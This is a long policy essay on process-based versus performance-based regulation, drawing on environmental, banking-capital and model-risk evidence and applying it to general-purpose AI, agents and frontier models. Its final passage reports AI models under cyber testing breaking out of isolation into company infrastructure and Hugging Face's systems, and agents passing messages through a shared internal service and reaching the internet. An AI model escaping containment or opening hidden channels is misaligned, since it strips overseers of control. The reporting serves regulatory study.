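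FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point* (2001) combines required planning with a numerical performance standard. A juice maker must treat its juice to destroy 99.999% of the most resistant dangerous microbe likely to be in it. It could write an excellent plan and still break the rule if its pasteuriser ran too cool. Minor and Parrett's result therefore supports planning combined with a measured target, but doesn't show how much planning would have achieved alone. The AI Act's accuracy requirement has no such numerical target.

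Coglianese and Crum cite studies by Bennear and by Minor and Parrett in support of process rules for AI, but concede that good results are "never guaranteed". The concession matters because both studies report averages, which would still look good if half the plants cut their releases sharply and the other half only filled in forms.

### Which firms follow through

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied American plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see when a commitment to self-policing led to better compliance. Plants that made this commitment promised to look for their own violations and report them to the regulator.

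Plants were more likely to keep their promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on a firm's wish to behave well but can't replace enforcement that firms fear.

Toffel and Short's earlier study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), looked at accidents. Plants that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators then inspected them less closely, according to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008). But Toffel and Short found strong evidence of this only for plants with clean records. Among plants with a troubled history, they found no such improvement and no sign that regulators had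 relaxed their scrutiny, so regulators could apparently tell which plants to trust.

These plants had volunteered, which makes the good results harder to interpret. A well-run factory may join a self-policing programme because it expects to find little wrong. Cary Coglianese pointed out in *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that a clean factory may owe little to its environmental management system. A law that covers every firm avoids the problem of volunteers, but it also covers firms that would never have volunteered, and Short and Toffel's results for such firms are discouraging.

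A regulator that requires every AI provider to manage its risks shouldn't expect the average provider to respond as well as the most committed one. It should expect to spend much of its inspection budget on firms with bad records. New AI companies have no record, so the regulator will have to inspect them to find out how they manage their risks.

Inspection also affects how reliable the reported figures are. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. If a factory has been reporting 50 tonnes and releasing 80, a competent inspector may get it to release 70 and report 70, so the official figure rises by 20 tonnes even though pollution falls by 10. An AI regulator that starts checking incident reports seriously should expect reported incidents to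 rise at first, and shouldn't let ministers treat that rise as failure.

### Why a bank gains from a low estimate

Unlike factories and juice makers, banks depend on statistical models, and bank supervisors have decades of experience with rules that rely on a firm's assessment of its own models. The best evidence comes from capital rules, which are separate from the model risk guidance.

A bank's capital is, roughly, its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators set a minimum because a bank that expects a government rescue has reason to borrow too much. Under Basel I, the first international agreement, the minimum depended on broad categories. An ordinary loan to a company carried a risk weight of 100%, however sound the company was, so with a basic requirement of 8%, a $1 million loan needed $80,000 of capital.

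This treated a loan to a thriving manufacturer like a loan to a failing one. The 2004 agreement, Basel II, therefore let banks with approved systems calculate the weight from their own estimates, chiefly the probability that the borrower will default within a year. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) includes a curve showing how the weight depends on that probability. For a typical three-year loan, lowering the estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the risk weight from about 90% to 75%. The capital required for a $1 million loan then falls from $72,000 to $60,000, which frees $12,000 for other uses even though the borrower hasn't changed.

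The bank's managers may benefit too, since banks often judge them by the return on shareholders' money, which rises when the same profit needs less capital. A team can get this result without lying, by choosing whichever of two defensible sets of past data gives a lower capital requirement.

### Two estimates of the same borrower

Germany introduced the new system in 2007. Only the largest banks adopted it, because it required an expensive risk management system that the supervisor had to certify. Those banks moved their loans over one portfolio at a time, as the supervisor approved each model. This allowed a good test, because for several years the same bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements didn't.

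*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's records of individual loans up to 2012. A company might have borrowed from two banks in these records, one that had already moved its loan to the new system and one that was still waiting for approval. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the company would default in the next year, but only the first could hold less capital by giving a low estimate.

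The banks that could save capital gave estimates 22% to 29% lower for the same company in the same year. At a typical estimate, that reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. Behn and his co-authors also found that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The severe recession during this period probably doesn't explain the shortfall, because the same recession hit borrowers whose loans were still outside the new system, and estimates for those loans didn't show the same downward bias. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans covered by their own models, which suggests that their loan officers had noticed risks missing from the official estimates. The bias was worse at banks with more to gain from it, such as those short of capital.

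When a bank moved an existing borrower to the new system, its estimate for that borrower didn't change significantly, so staff don't seem to have lowered the estimates already on file. But by 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated actual defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. A validator who checked only whether existing borrowers' estimates had changed would have missed this problem. Behn and colleagues compare it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people are rewarded for it.

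They think the most natural explanation is that banks used their discretion to reduce their capital, though they accept that others are possible. Whichever explanation is right, the result is uncomfortable for supporters of process rules, because these banks had the required systems and a supervisor had examined and approved the models. The supervisor couldn't check every choice, because many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

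### Fifteen banks and one set of loans

Plosser and Santos found a similar pattern in American data, using a different method. When a company wants to borrow more than a single bank is willing to lend, several banks share the loan, and the largest of these banks must each report their own estimate of the company's chance of default. Plosser and Santos collected these estimates from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013, for loans to more than 7,500 borrowers, and compared each estimate with the median for the same loan.

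One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. Some spread is natural because forecasters disagree, but banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. For each percentage point by which a bank's main capital ratio was lower, its estimate was 0.07 percentage points lower on average. Across portfolios, the difference in estimates between banks with low and high capital was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

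Plosser and Santos considered several innocent explanations. Poor skill should make a bank's estimates erratic rather than consistently low. A bank willing to take risks might both hold little capital and be optimistic about its borrowers, but the pattern remained when they compared each bank with itself at different times. The pattern was also stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less, and for larger loans, which affect the capital ratio more. Estimates from banks with little capital also explained less about the interest rates those banks charged, as if the banks had left some of what they knew out of their official estimates.

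The study compares banks' estimates with each other rather than with actual defaults, so it can't show which estimates were right. If most banks were too pessimistic, the banks with the lowest estimates might have been the most accurate.

*Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013), a study by two Federal Reserve economists, compared risk estimates from nine large American banks. The estimates differed a great deal, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. Much of the difference is therefore probably ordinary disagreement, with some bias added in some banks at some times. A supervisor who treats every low estimate as cheating will waste a lot of effort.

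### Checking trading losses every day

Regulators use daily trading losses to check banks' estimates of risk. These losses are known by evening, whereas a loan may take years to go bad. Each bank reports a value at risk, which is a loss that its trading should exceed on only one day in 100. If losses exceed that figure more often, the bank has probably set it too low.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these breaches at 16 large commercial banks in North America and Europe from 2002 to 2013, using 497 quarters of bank data. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 breaches per quarter. The average over the whole period was close to that, at 0.54. But it was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, so the models were least accurate when people most needed them.

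A crisis can cause unexpected losses at any bank, so the researchers examined which banks had more breaches. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, roughly triple the usual rate. This estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for market shocks that affected all of them in the same quarter. A bank with little capital might well take more risk, but that should raise the risk figure it reports without changing the number of breaches.

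The small penalty for breaches helps explain why banks are tempted to underreport their risk. A bank's capital requirement for trading is a multiple of its reported value at risk, and regulators raise the multiple from three to as much as four if the bank has too many breaches in a year. Suppose the true figure is $100 million, so that an honest bank must hold $300 million. If the bank reports $80 million, it needs only $240 million. Assuming that its gains and losses follow a bell curve, it will have about eight breaches a year instead of two or three. The regulator will notice and raise the multiple, but even at four the requirement is only $320 million if the bank keeps reporting $80 million. The bank has held $60 million less when capital was scarce, and later must hold at most $20 million more than an honest bank. In a calm year, the regulator might not notice the underreporting.

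Banks also face closer scrutiny from the fifth breach in a year. Begley and colleagues found that banks just over that threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. They argue that the quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change so sharply at the fifth breach, but the bank's incentive does. A bank under the threshold still wants to avoid the scrutiny, while a bank over it is already being scrutinized. Penalties for AI firms should be designed with this in mind, because if the main consequence comes with the first serious report, a firm that has made one has less reason to avoid the next.

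### What 200 inspections found

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, decided in 2016 to inspect their models. Its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which produced more than 5,800 findings. The ECB rated about 30% of the findings as severe. The problems were common in every kind of model.

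| What the inspectors examined | Investigations with at least one severe finding |
|---|---|
| Chance of default, for loans to households and small firms | 67% |
| Size of the loss after default, for the same loans | 95% |
| Both of these, for loans to larger companies and banks | 96% |
| Method of calculating value at risk | About 60% |
| Validation and governance of models for trading partners' defaults | 60% |

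The ECB planned 253 formal decisions in response to its findings, 74% of which restricted or modified the use of a model. It expected these decisions, together with the model changes it approved along the way, to raise the risk-weighted value of the assets concerned by 12%, or about €275 billion. At the basic 8% requirement, that corresponds to €22 billion of capital. The banks' core capital ratios fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points.

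This is the clearest case here of inspection changing more than paperwork. Supervisors had already approved these models, and the banks had validation teams, but a thorough inspection still changed how much capital the banks needed.

The number of findings is weaker evidence of bad faith, because the ECB says that some arose from national supervisors interpreting the rules differently or from nobody explaining the rules properly. It concluded that banks could generally continue to use their models. The 12% rise also does not prove that the errors leaned towards low estimates. The inspectors imposed restrictions where they thought a bank had too little capital, so the total would probably have risen even if the errors had gone equally in both directions.

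The ECB also reviewed how 55 of the banks organised their work on models. Although the banks were closely supervised, few had a comprehensive framework for model risk management, and almost half lacked complete guidelines on documenting models. Many validation teams didn't run all the appropriate tests or hadn't set adequate thresholds for comparing forecasts with results, and some weren't independent enough.

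Better organisation might not have improved the numbers much. The ECB believes that such requirements generally matter less to the differences between banks' results than modelling choices do, although it admits that it can't demonstrate this. It also noticed that it was more likely to order a bank to change its method where the rules were specific, as on how to calculate a default rate. Where the rules left the method to the bank, it often told the bank to document, analyse and justify its method. Regulators can therefore encourage paper compliance themselves. An inspector who has no standard for the right answer tends to ask for a better explanation, and a bank can supply one without changing the model. The AI Act's requirements for "appropriate" accuracy and "acceptable" risk will often leave inspectors without such a standard.

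### How far the banking evidence applies to AI

The capital studies are much stronger evidence against rewarding a firm for a favourable assessment of itself than against asking for the assessment. Capital rules directly reward a bank for a low estimate, but guidance on validating models doesn't. A lender that follows the model risk guidance gets no capital relief for predicting 200 defaults instead of 260, and it loses money if it prices its loans on the wrong number. Behn and colleagues' comparison supports this distinction, because the same banks showed no such bias in estimates that didn't affect their capital.

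Yet a firm can gain from a favourable assessment even when no capital is involved, for example when a bank ranks a model as immaterial. Suppose a full validation costs $100,000 and the lighter treatment costs $10,000. A bank that moves 40 models into the lower tier saves $3.6 million. That is far less than the sums in the capital studies, and a bank that skimps on validation may lose money on bad loans.

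A firm is more tempted to judge in its own favour when its judgment decides whether it has any duties at all. A provider that claims an exception under Article 6(3) of the AI Act escapes almost all the high-risk requirements, and the people its system harms may be strangers to it. Developers of the most capable models face a similar temptation when their own tests determine which safeguards they must apply. The banking evidence suggests that regulators should rely less on a firm's judgment the more the firm saves through a favourable answer and the less it suffers if that answer is wrong.

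Bank supervisors can also catch wrong answers more easily than AI regulators can. The largest American banks have government examiners assigned to them year-round, while most AI firms have never dealt with one. Begley and colleagues could count breaches because each bank had committed to a number that could be checked against market results the next day. A hiring tool that rejects a good candidate produces no loss that anyone can count. If banks understated their risks despite having assigned examiners and losses that showed up daily, firms with neither could presumably do so more easily, provided they have something to gain.

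Being close to the firm isn't always an advantage, though. *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), a later review of the research, reports that greater distance between banks and their supervisors limits the use of discretion. It also notes that national regulators weigh stability against the competitiveness of their own banks. A government that hopes to build a national AI industry will face the same trade-off, and an inspector who depends on a firm's goodwill for access may be reluctant to offend it.

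They prefer simpler rules that leave less room for discretion, such as a leverage ratio, which requires capital as a fixed share of a bank's assets whatever its models predict. A regulator could similarly set a minimum requirement for AI that companies cannot reduce through self-assessment. For example, it could require every lender to compare its model's predictions with actual defaults once a year, even if the lender considers the model immaterial. This would waste some work on harmless models, as the old annual reviews did.

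AI regulators could also use the researchers' methods. A regulator could give the same 1,000 anonymised applications to ten lenders and see whose model gave unusual answers. As with the shared loans, this would reveal disagreement without showing who was right, but it would help inspectors decide which lenders to examine first. The AI Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set beforehand. If a provider has recorded an expected error rate, an inspector can later compare it with the actual rate wherever the outcomes are observable.

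### The missing study of SR 11-7

None of these studies isolates the effect of SR 11-7, the 2011 bank guidance. Behn and colleagues studied German capital rules, and the ECB inspected European banks. Plosser and Santos's data come mostly from the years after the guidance appeared. They show that biased estimates persisted at large banks, but not whether the bias would have been worse without the guidance.

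Begley and colleagues' figures don't establish that SR 11-7 reduced breaches. The rate fell to 0.15 per quarter between 2010 and 2013, but markets had also calmed down by then, and the rate had been even lower before the crisis, when the guidance didn't exist.

The effect of the guidance is hard to measure. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the guidance to all their banks at once, which left few similar banks to compare them with. In the same years, Congress and the regulators were imposing stress tests and higher capital requirements. The FDIC didn't adopt the guidance until 2017, so its banks could serve as a comparison group for the first six years, but they were mostly much smaller.

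The 2026 revision allows a better test, because researchers could compare banks just below its $30 billion threshold with banks just above it. If validation improves models, the smaller banks' forecasts should gradually get worse relative to the larger banks' forecasts. Supervisors can collect forecasts and defaults from both groups, and they would learn most by starting before the smaller banks cut their validation teams.

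## General-purpose models and agents under both kinds of rule

The factories, juice makers and banks in those studies managed processes and models with known purposes, but a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no single purpose. A bank employee can use the same model to write a birthday message and to assess a mortgage application. A use-based law requires someone to decide what such a system is for, while validators working under a process rule need a defined task and, ideally, a later outcome to compare with the model's output.

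Agents make both problems worse. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps, such as searching files, sending emails or making payments, with little supervision. If a bank manager tells an agent to clear a backlog of loan applications, the agent may rank the applicants along the way. The bank would then be using AI for a purpose none of its staff had chosen.

### A chatbot sold for everything

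Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification covers general-purpose systems. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The system would then be high-risk, particularly if its abilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

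The AI Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its foreseeable misuse, which by definition falls outside that purpose. Under paragraph 12, however, if a provider could have foreseen a high-risk use and didn't rule it out, that use counts as intended.

Suppose a company advertises a chatbot for "any task at work". The chatbot can filter job applications, mark exams and assess borrowers, all of which are on the Act's high-risk list. If the company says nothing about these uses, it must meet all the high-risk duties. The company would have to declare how accurately the chatbot marks exams and assesses borrowers, although it may never have tested either.

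The Commission would read the instructions, contracts, usage policy, advertising and technical documents together. It wants any limits to be clear, concrete and consistent across all of them. The company would therefore have to exclude each listed use, and a disclaimer wouldn't be enough if its website showed a manager using the chatbot to pick candidates.

If the draft is read literally and the company doesn't exclude high-risk uses, even an office that wants the chatbot only for writing letters becomes the deployer of a high-risk system. Most providers will presumably choose to exclude such uses.

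Paragraph 12 concerns what providers write and say about a system, and doesn't require them to make the system refuse requests. A chatbot that ranks job applicants on request could therefore stay out of the high-risk category if its provider has consistently told people not to use it for that purpose. A filter would be a stronger safeguard, but it would have to distinguish a recruiter's shortlist from a football coach's, and a recruiter could pretend to be a coach.

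### Who takes on the duties when the purpose changes

If the provider's exclusions are good enough, the duties pass to a business that ignores them. Under Article 25, as the Commission summarises it, a deployer, distributor, importer or other party can take on a provider's obligations in any of these ways:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
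- changing the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Changing a chatbot's purpose may involve no technical work. A shop owner who pastes 80 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best ten has arguably changed its purpose. She would then have to produce technical documentation and set up risk management and quality management systems for a product whose training data she has never seen.

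A supplier that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses doesn't have to help, so the exclusions that keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category can also leave the shop owner without the information she needs to comply.

This makes some sense, because a company that has forbidden a use shouldn't be responsible for it, and the shop owner could buy a recruitment tool whose provider has already done the compliance work. But a person who pastes CVs into a chatbot probably hasn't read Article 25. When the Commission published its draft, it was preparing separate guidelines on the article, which may settle whether the article covers occasional use like hers.

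### Medical advice from a general model

American medical device law has a similar problem with general-purpose models. The FDA generally treats software that advises doctors as a medical device if it issues specific instructions on diagnosis or treatment, if doctors can't review the basis of its advice, or if it deals with an emergency. Software that advises patients is a device even if none of these conditions applies. The agency authorises each device for a specific purpose, and as of 2024 it hadn't authorised any language model to support clinical decisions.

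In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested whether an instruction could keep a model from acting as a regulated device. They told the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 to follow criteria based on the FDA's for software that isn't a device. They then asked about preventive care and about an emergency, such as a stroke or an opioid overdose, in each of five clinical settings, and repeated each set of questions five times.

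Neither model's final answers on preventive care broke the criteria. When asked about emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice in all 25 responses and Llama-3 in 13, without any manipulative prompting. When the researchers added a plea from a desperate intern, GPT-4's count fell to 20 and Llama-3's to nine.

Breaking it may have been right, because much of the advice was to call an ambulance or to give naloxone for an opioid overdose, as a bystander should. Weissman and his co-authors considered all the advice clinically appropriate, but they list Llama-3 as recommending aspirin for a severe allergic reaction and for an opioid overdose, and aspirin isn't standard treatment for either.

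Both models are old, and the researchers used only an instruction to limit them, so the results don't show that developers can't keep today's models within limits. But they do show how far a system's behaviour can depart from a written limit, and paragraph 12 depends on such limits. Users also depart from written limits. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that general-purpose models carry warnings against using them for clinical decisions, while the public increasingly uses them for decisions about health.

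Weissman and colleagues suggest that the FDA could create a route for authorising general decision support, or assess the firm instead of each device. Assessing the firm would be closer to a process-based rule. But they admit that nobody knows the best way to establish the safety of a system with so many uses, and a process-based rule doesn't remove that difficulty. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* finds that when providers adapt a general model to a medical task, the model's general capabilities conflict with the risk management process in EU medical device law.

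### What a validator can and can't test

A bank can check a credit score against whether the borrower defaults, but it has no similar outcome against which to check a model-written letter. Reviewers can mark letters for accuracy and tone, though they may disagree, and the same request may produce a different letter tomorrow. The supplier may also replace the underlying model, so last month's marks may apply to a system the bank no longer uses.

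Summaries are easier to test because a reviewer can check them against the original file. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1%, since a sample that size would contain none about one time in 20. A bank that produced 50,000 summaries a year might then have 500 with serious errors. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 summaries and find no serious errors. At 20 minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of work, and a new version of the model would require fresh tests.

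Networks of agents are even harder to validate. Suppose five agents handle a loan application in turn, each making a mistake in 2% of cases. If the mistakes are independent and no agent corrects another's, about 10% of applications will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096). A validator who tested each agent separately would find a 2% error rate each time and could miss the higher combined rate.

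### Why SR 26-2 leaves generative AI out

In a footnote to their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other American bank agencies exclude generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance would not have covered much of what a chatbot does anyway, because it defines a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates. The agencies still expect banks to use their wider risk management and governance practices to determine what controls such tools need.

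Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, confirmed this position in May. She said that the guidance applies to traditional models and basic AI, and that she expects other risk management practices to support the adoption of generative AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The OCC announced in April that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents.

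The exclusion depends on the technology, not on how the bank uses it. The guidance applies if a large bank uses a conventional statistical model to score borrowers, but not if it uses a language model for the same task, although the language model is probably harder to explain and has a shorter record in lending.

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, accepts that the old guidance suited language models badly and that applying it rigidly was slowing useful projects. But it criticizes the agencies for removing that framework without replacing it. Under the old guidance, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. The article raises the question of who is responsible for a mistake that passes through several agents.

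The agencies had a reasonable case for waiting. Examiners who enforce unsuitable tests tend to get paperwork instead of better models, as the European inspections of banks suggested. But banks are already using the technology, so waiting leaves each bank to design its own tests, and a bank in a hurry to launch a product has reason to make them easy.

### How the OCC's examiners rank uses

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for its examiners. The title, *Super Intelligence*, refers to AI in general, not specifically to machines cleverer than people. The OCC took the term from an executive order and uses it for the technologies called artificial intelligence in federal law.

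Under the framework, a bank may rank its uses of AI by the possible consequences of failure, how much power the system has to act, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-following agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Uses with more serious consequences may call for tighter limits on what the system can do alone, closer human oversight and more independent validation. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person reviewed and approved the result.

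Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists further considerations, including whether the bank can reverse a bad decision, how sensitive the data are and what the system is allowed to do. Before deploying a system, and again after a material change, the bank may record what the system is for, what it isn't for, which data it can access and when a person must step in.

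The framework also distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves each output before the bank uses it, from a "human on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene. High volume can weaken the first kind of oversight, since an officer who approves 400 outputs in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The OCC therefore includes the volume of work among the factors that determine how people should be involved.

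This approach sorts systems by use within a process-based regime, and it suits general-purpose systems better than sorting by the provider's intended purpose. A bank can rank the same chatbot low in the mail room and high in the loan department. The chatbot's provider has to write one description of the product for all its customers.

The framework's weakness is that it requires nothing of banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess their own systems. Banks will probably study it anyway to learn what an examiner might ask. Examiners may also use it at small banks, adjusting for size and risk. A bank with $5 billion in assets could therefore face questions about a chatbot that writes letters, while SR 26-2 generally doesn't cover the bank's credit-scoring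 model.

### Canada, Britain and Singapore

Other supervisors have seen the same technology and decided to include it.

| Guidance | Does it cover generative AI? | Main firms covered | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, SR 26-2 | No | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | April 2026 |
| United States, OCC examiner framework | Yes | Banks the OCC supervises | November 2026 |
| Canada, Guideline E-23 | Yes | All federally regulated financial institutions | May 2027 |
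| Britain, model risk principles | Yes, where the tool counts as a model | Banks that use approved internal models to set their capital | May 2024 |
| Singapore, AI risk guidelines | Yes, including agents | All financial institutions | October 2027 |

Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), did almost the opposite of the American agencies. Its earlier guideline covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, according to the law firm DWW. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025) covers any method, including machine learning, that processes input data to generate results. A chatbot that writes letters or summaries is a model under this definition, because the text it produces is a result.

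Firms asked OSFI whether they could exclude low-risk uses, such as summarising documents or writing marketing emails with ChatGPT, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI told them to rate each model by how they use it in their own organisation, rather than writing a special exclusion, and said that its principles don't vary with the type of algorithm. A firm can exempt a model with negligible risk from most of the requirements, but it must have a robust process for approving and tracking exemptions.

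The guideline also requires a firm to list the approved uses of every model whose risk isn't negligible, monitor how staff use it, and update the model's rating when the use materially changes. Firms that buy models asked for a grace period to validate a supplier's updates after putting them into service. OSFI refused, though it lets firms make exceptions for limited uses. It also made no allowance for suppliers that won't share documents.

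OSFI's approach shows that a process rule can cover generative AI if it defines "model" broadly enough. But the firm must then decide how to rate each use, which is hard, and it has the usual temptation to choose a low rating. Nobody knows yet how Canadian firms will respond, because the guideline doesn't take effect until 2027.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued its model risk principles in 2023. They contain little about generative AI specifically, but their definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, which can include text.

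The Monetary Authority of Singapore wrote separate guidelines for AI instead of extending its rules on models. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, it issued them on 7 October 2026, and they apply to all forms of AI. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) describes the version proposed in 2025, which covered oversight, risk management systems, controls throughout a system's life, and the skills that firms need. In July 2026 the authority and a group of financial firms also published a framework for agents that carry out financial tasks, with safeguards that apply while the agents are running.

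### The Swiss army knife

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that general-purpose models strengthen the case for process rules. They compare such a model to a Swiss army knife. A standard-setter can specify the handle of a scalpel because surgeons use scalpels for a known purpose, but nobody can list everything people will do with a Swiss army knife. A language model has far more uses than the knife and can adapt to new ones.

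They also doubt that regulators can rely on performance standards. A restaurant might use a language model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen, and a regulator could measure how often it gets them right. If the restaurant then lets the model answer questions about allergies, a mistake could kill someone, and the regulator's measure of order accuracy wouldn't detect that risk. A performance standard might work for a narrow tool built on a general model, such as one that checks legal citations, but only while its purpose stays the same.

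Liability is also hard to assign, because a court might have to choose among the developer, the source of the training data, the firm that adapted the model and the user. Coglianese and Crum conclude that management-based regulation is arguably the only strategy that can handle so much variety. The duties of a general-purpose model's developer would include investigating likely uses, warning users of known problems and collecting reports from them.

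A rule on uses can also work for a tool with many functions, such as a knife. Airports ban almost all knives from aircraft cabins without listing everything a knife can do, because the rule applies to the passenger and the place. A ban on a particular use of AI can likewise apply whichever tool a firm chooses.

Coglianese and Crum recommend process rules because AI is varied and changes quickly. SR 26-2 is awkward for that argument, because the American agencies gave novelty and rapid change as their reasons for excluding generative AI from the best-known process regime. The most likely explanation is that the agencies' guidance describes one particular process, designed for numerical estimates. A general duty to look for dangers and test safeguards needn't be limited to numerical estimates, and OSFI's guideline isn't limited in that way.

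Developers also can't know every setting in which people will use their models. Coglianese and Crum point out that an experienced lawyer should notice when a language model invents a court case, while a prisoner representing himself probably won't. The developer may see the same question from both. An organisation that gives the model to prisoners knows who its users are, so it needs its own duties.

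### One assistant, three jobs

Suppose a national bank with $50 billion in assets lends in the United States, France and Canada, and buys a general-purpose assistant in early 2028. The supplier has clearly excluded credit decisions in all its materials. Staff first use the assistant to draft routine letters. A few months later they ask it to summarise loan files, and eventually a loan officer asks it to rank mortgage applicants.

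| Regime | Drafting letters | Summarising loan files | Ranking mortgage applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk; the bank supports its staff's understanding of AI | May be exempt as preparation for an assessment, but not if the summary profiles the applicant | High-risk; the bank has a provider's duties as well as a deployer's |
| SR 26-2 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, though a conventional scoring model would be |
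| OCC examiner framework | Low consequences; the bank may record the permitted use | Greater consequences; the bank may reassess the use, test the summaries and have officers check them | Serious consequences; examiners may look for close human oversight and independent testing |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Probably a low or negligible rating; the bank approves and tracks any exemption | The bank updates the rating and the approved uses, and reviews the model accordingly | Probably a high rating, with a rigorous independent review and approval |

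The summaries are the hardest step to classify under the AI Act because the assistant might produce two kinds. A summary that lists an applicant's income and two missed payments looks like preparation for the officer's decision, but one that calls her unreliable evaluates her, which is profiling, so the exception no longer applies.

It isn't clear who would write down the reasons for claiming the exception. The Act gives that task to the provider, but the supplier never intended its assistant for credit decisions, and the bank becomes a provider only if the system becomes high-risk. A bank that wrongly decided the exception applied might therefore leave no record of its reasons.

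When the officer starts ranking applicants, the bank has to assess the system's conformity, register it, assess its effect on fundamental rights and tell applicants about it. It also needs technical information that the supplier doesn't have to provide. Unless the bank can get that information by contract, its safest course is to forbid the ranking and use a model designed for credit scoring.

The American treatment is much looser, because neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's framework requires the bank to do anything. The laws on lending and discrimination still apply.

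This assumes that somebody notices the change. The move from letters to summaries is fairly easy to notice, because the assistant needs access to the loan files, which someone in the technology department probably has to grant. If the bank has recorded which data the assistant may use, as the OCC suggests, the request for access should prompt a new assessment.

The move from summaries to rankings has the most serious consequences and is the hardest change to see, because it may leave no such trace. The assistant can already read the files, so the officer only has to type a different question. Nobody buys software, changes code or asks for permission.

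The officer knows about it, but she is saving hours of work and may not realise that she has changed the system's legal status. The supplier might see it in usage data, if the contract allows access, but has little reason to search for customers who break its terms. French regulators could find the system in the EU database only if the bank had registered it. An applicant should receive a notice, but a bank that doesn't know it is using a high-risk system won't send one.

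That leaves the bank's own risk staff and its examiners. The Canadian guideline has the clearest instruction for the staff, requiring them to monitor usage and check that the model stays within its original scope. An OCC examiner could compare the recorded purpose with the assistant's logs if the bank had kept both. The bank could also limit the assistant to one loan file at a time, which would stop an officer from ranking 200 applicants in one request. The officer could still ask for a score out of ten for each applicant and sort the scores herself, so someone would also have to read a sample of the logs.

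## Process duties for developers of the most capable models

Ranking loan applicants is a use of AI that a legislature could list and an inspector could look for. Some lawmakers worry about dangers that arise before customers use a model, while a company is still training it or only its own staff can reach it. They would keep the process duties but trigger them by the model's capability or the developer's size, regardless of how customers use the product. People in the field call the most capable models "frontier" models.

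### Danger before anyone has a use for the model

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities and relied on technical barriers to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past those barriers and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

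Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service that supplied software components. They also reached the internet through that service.

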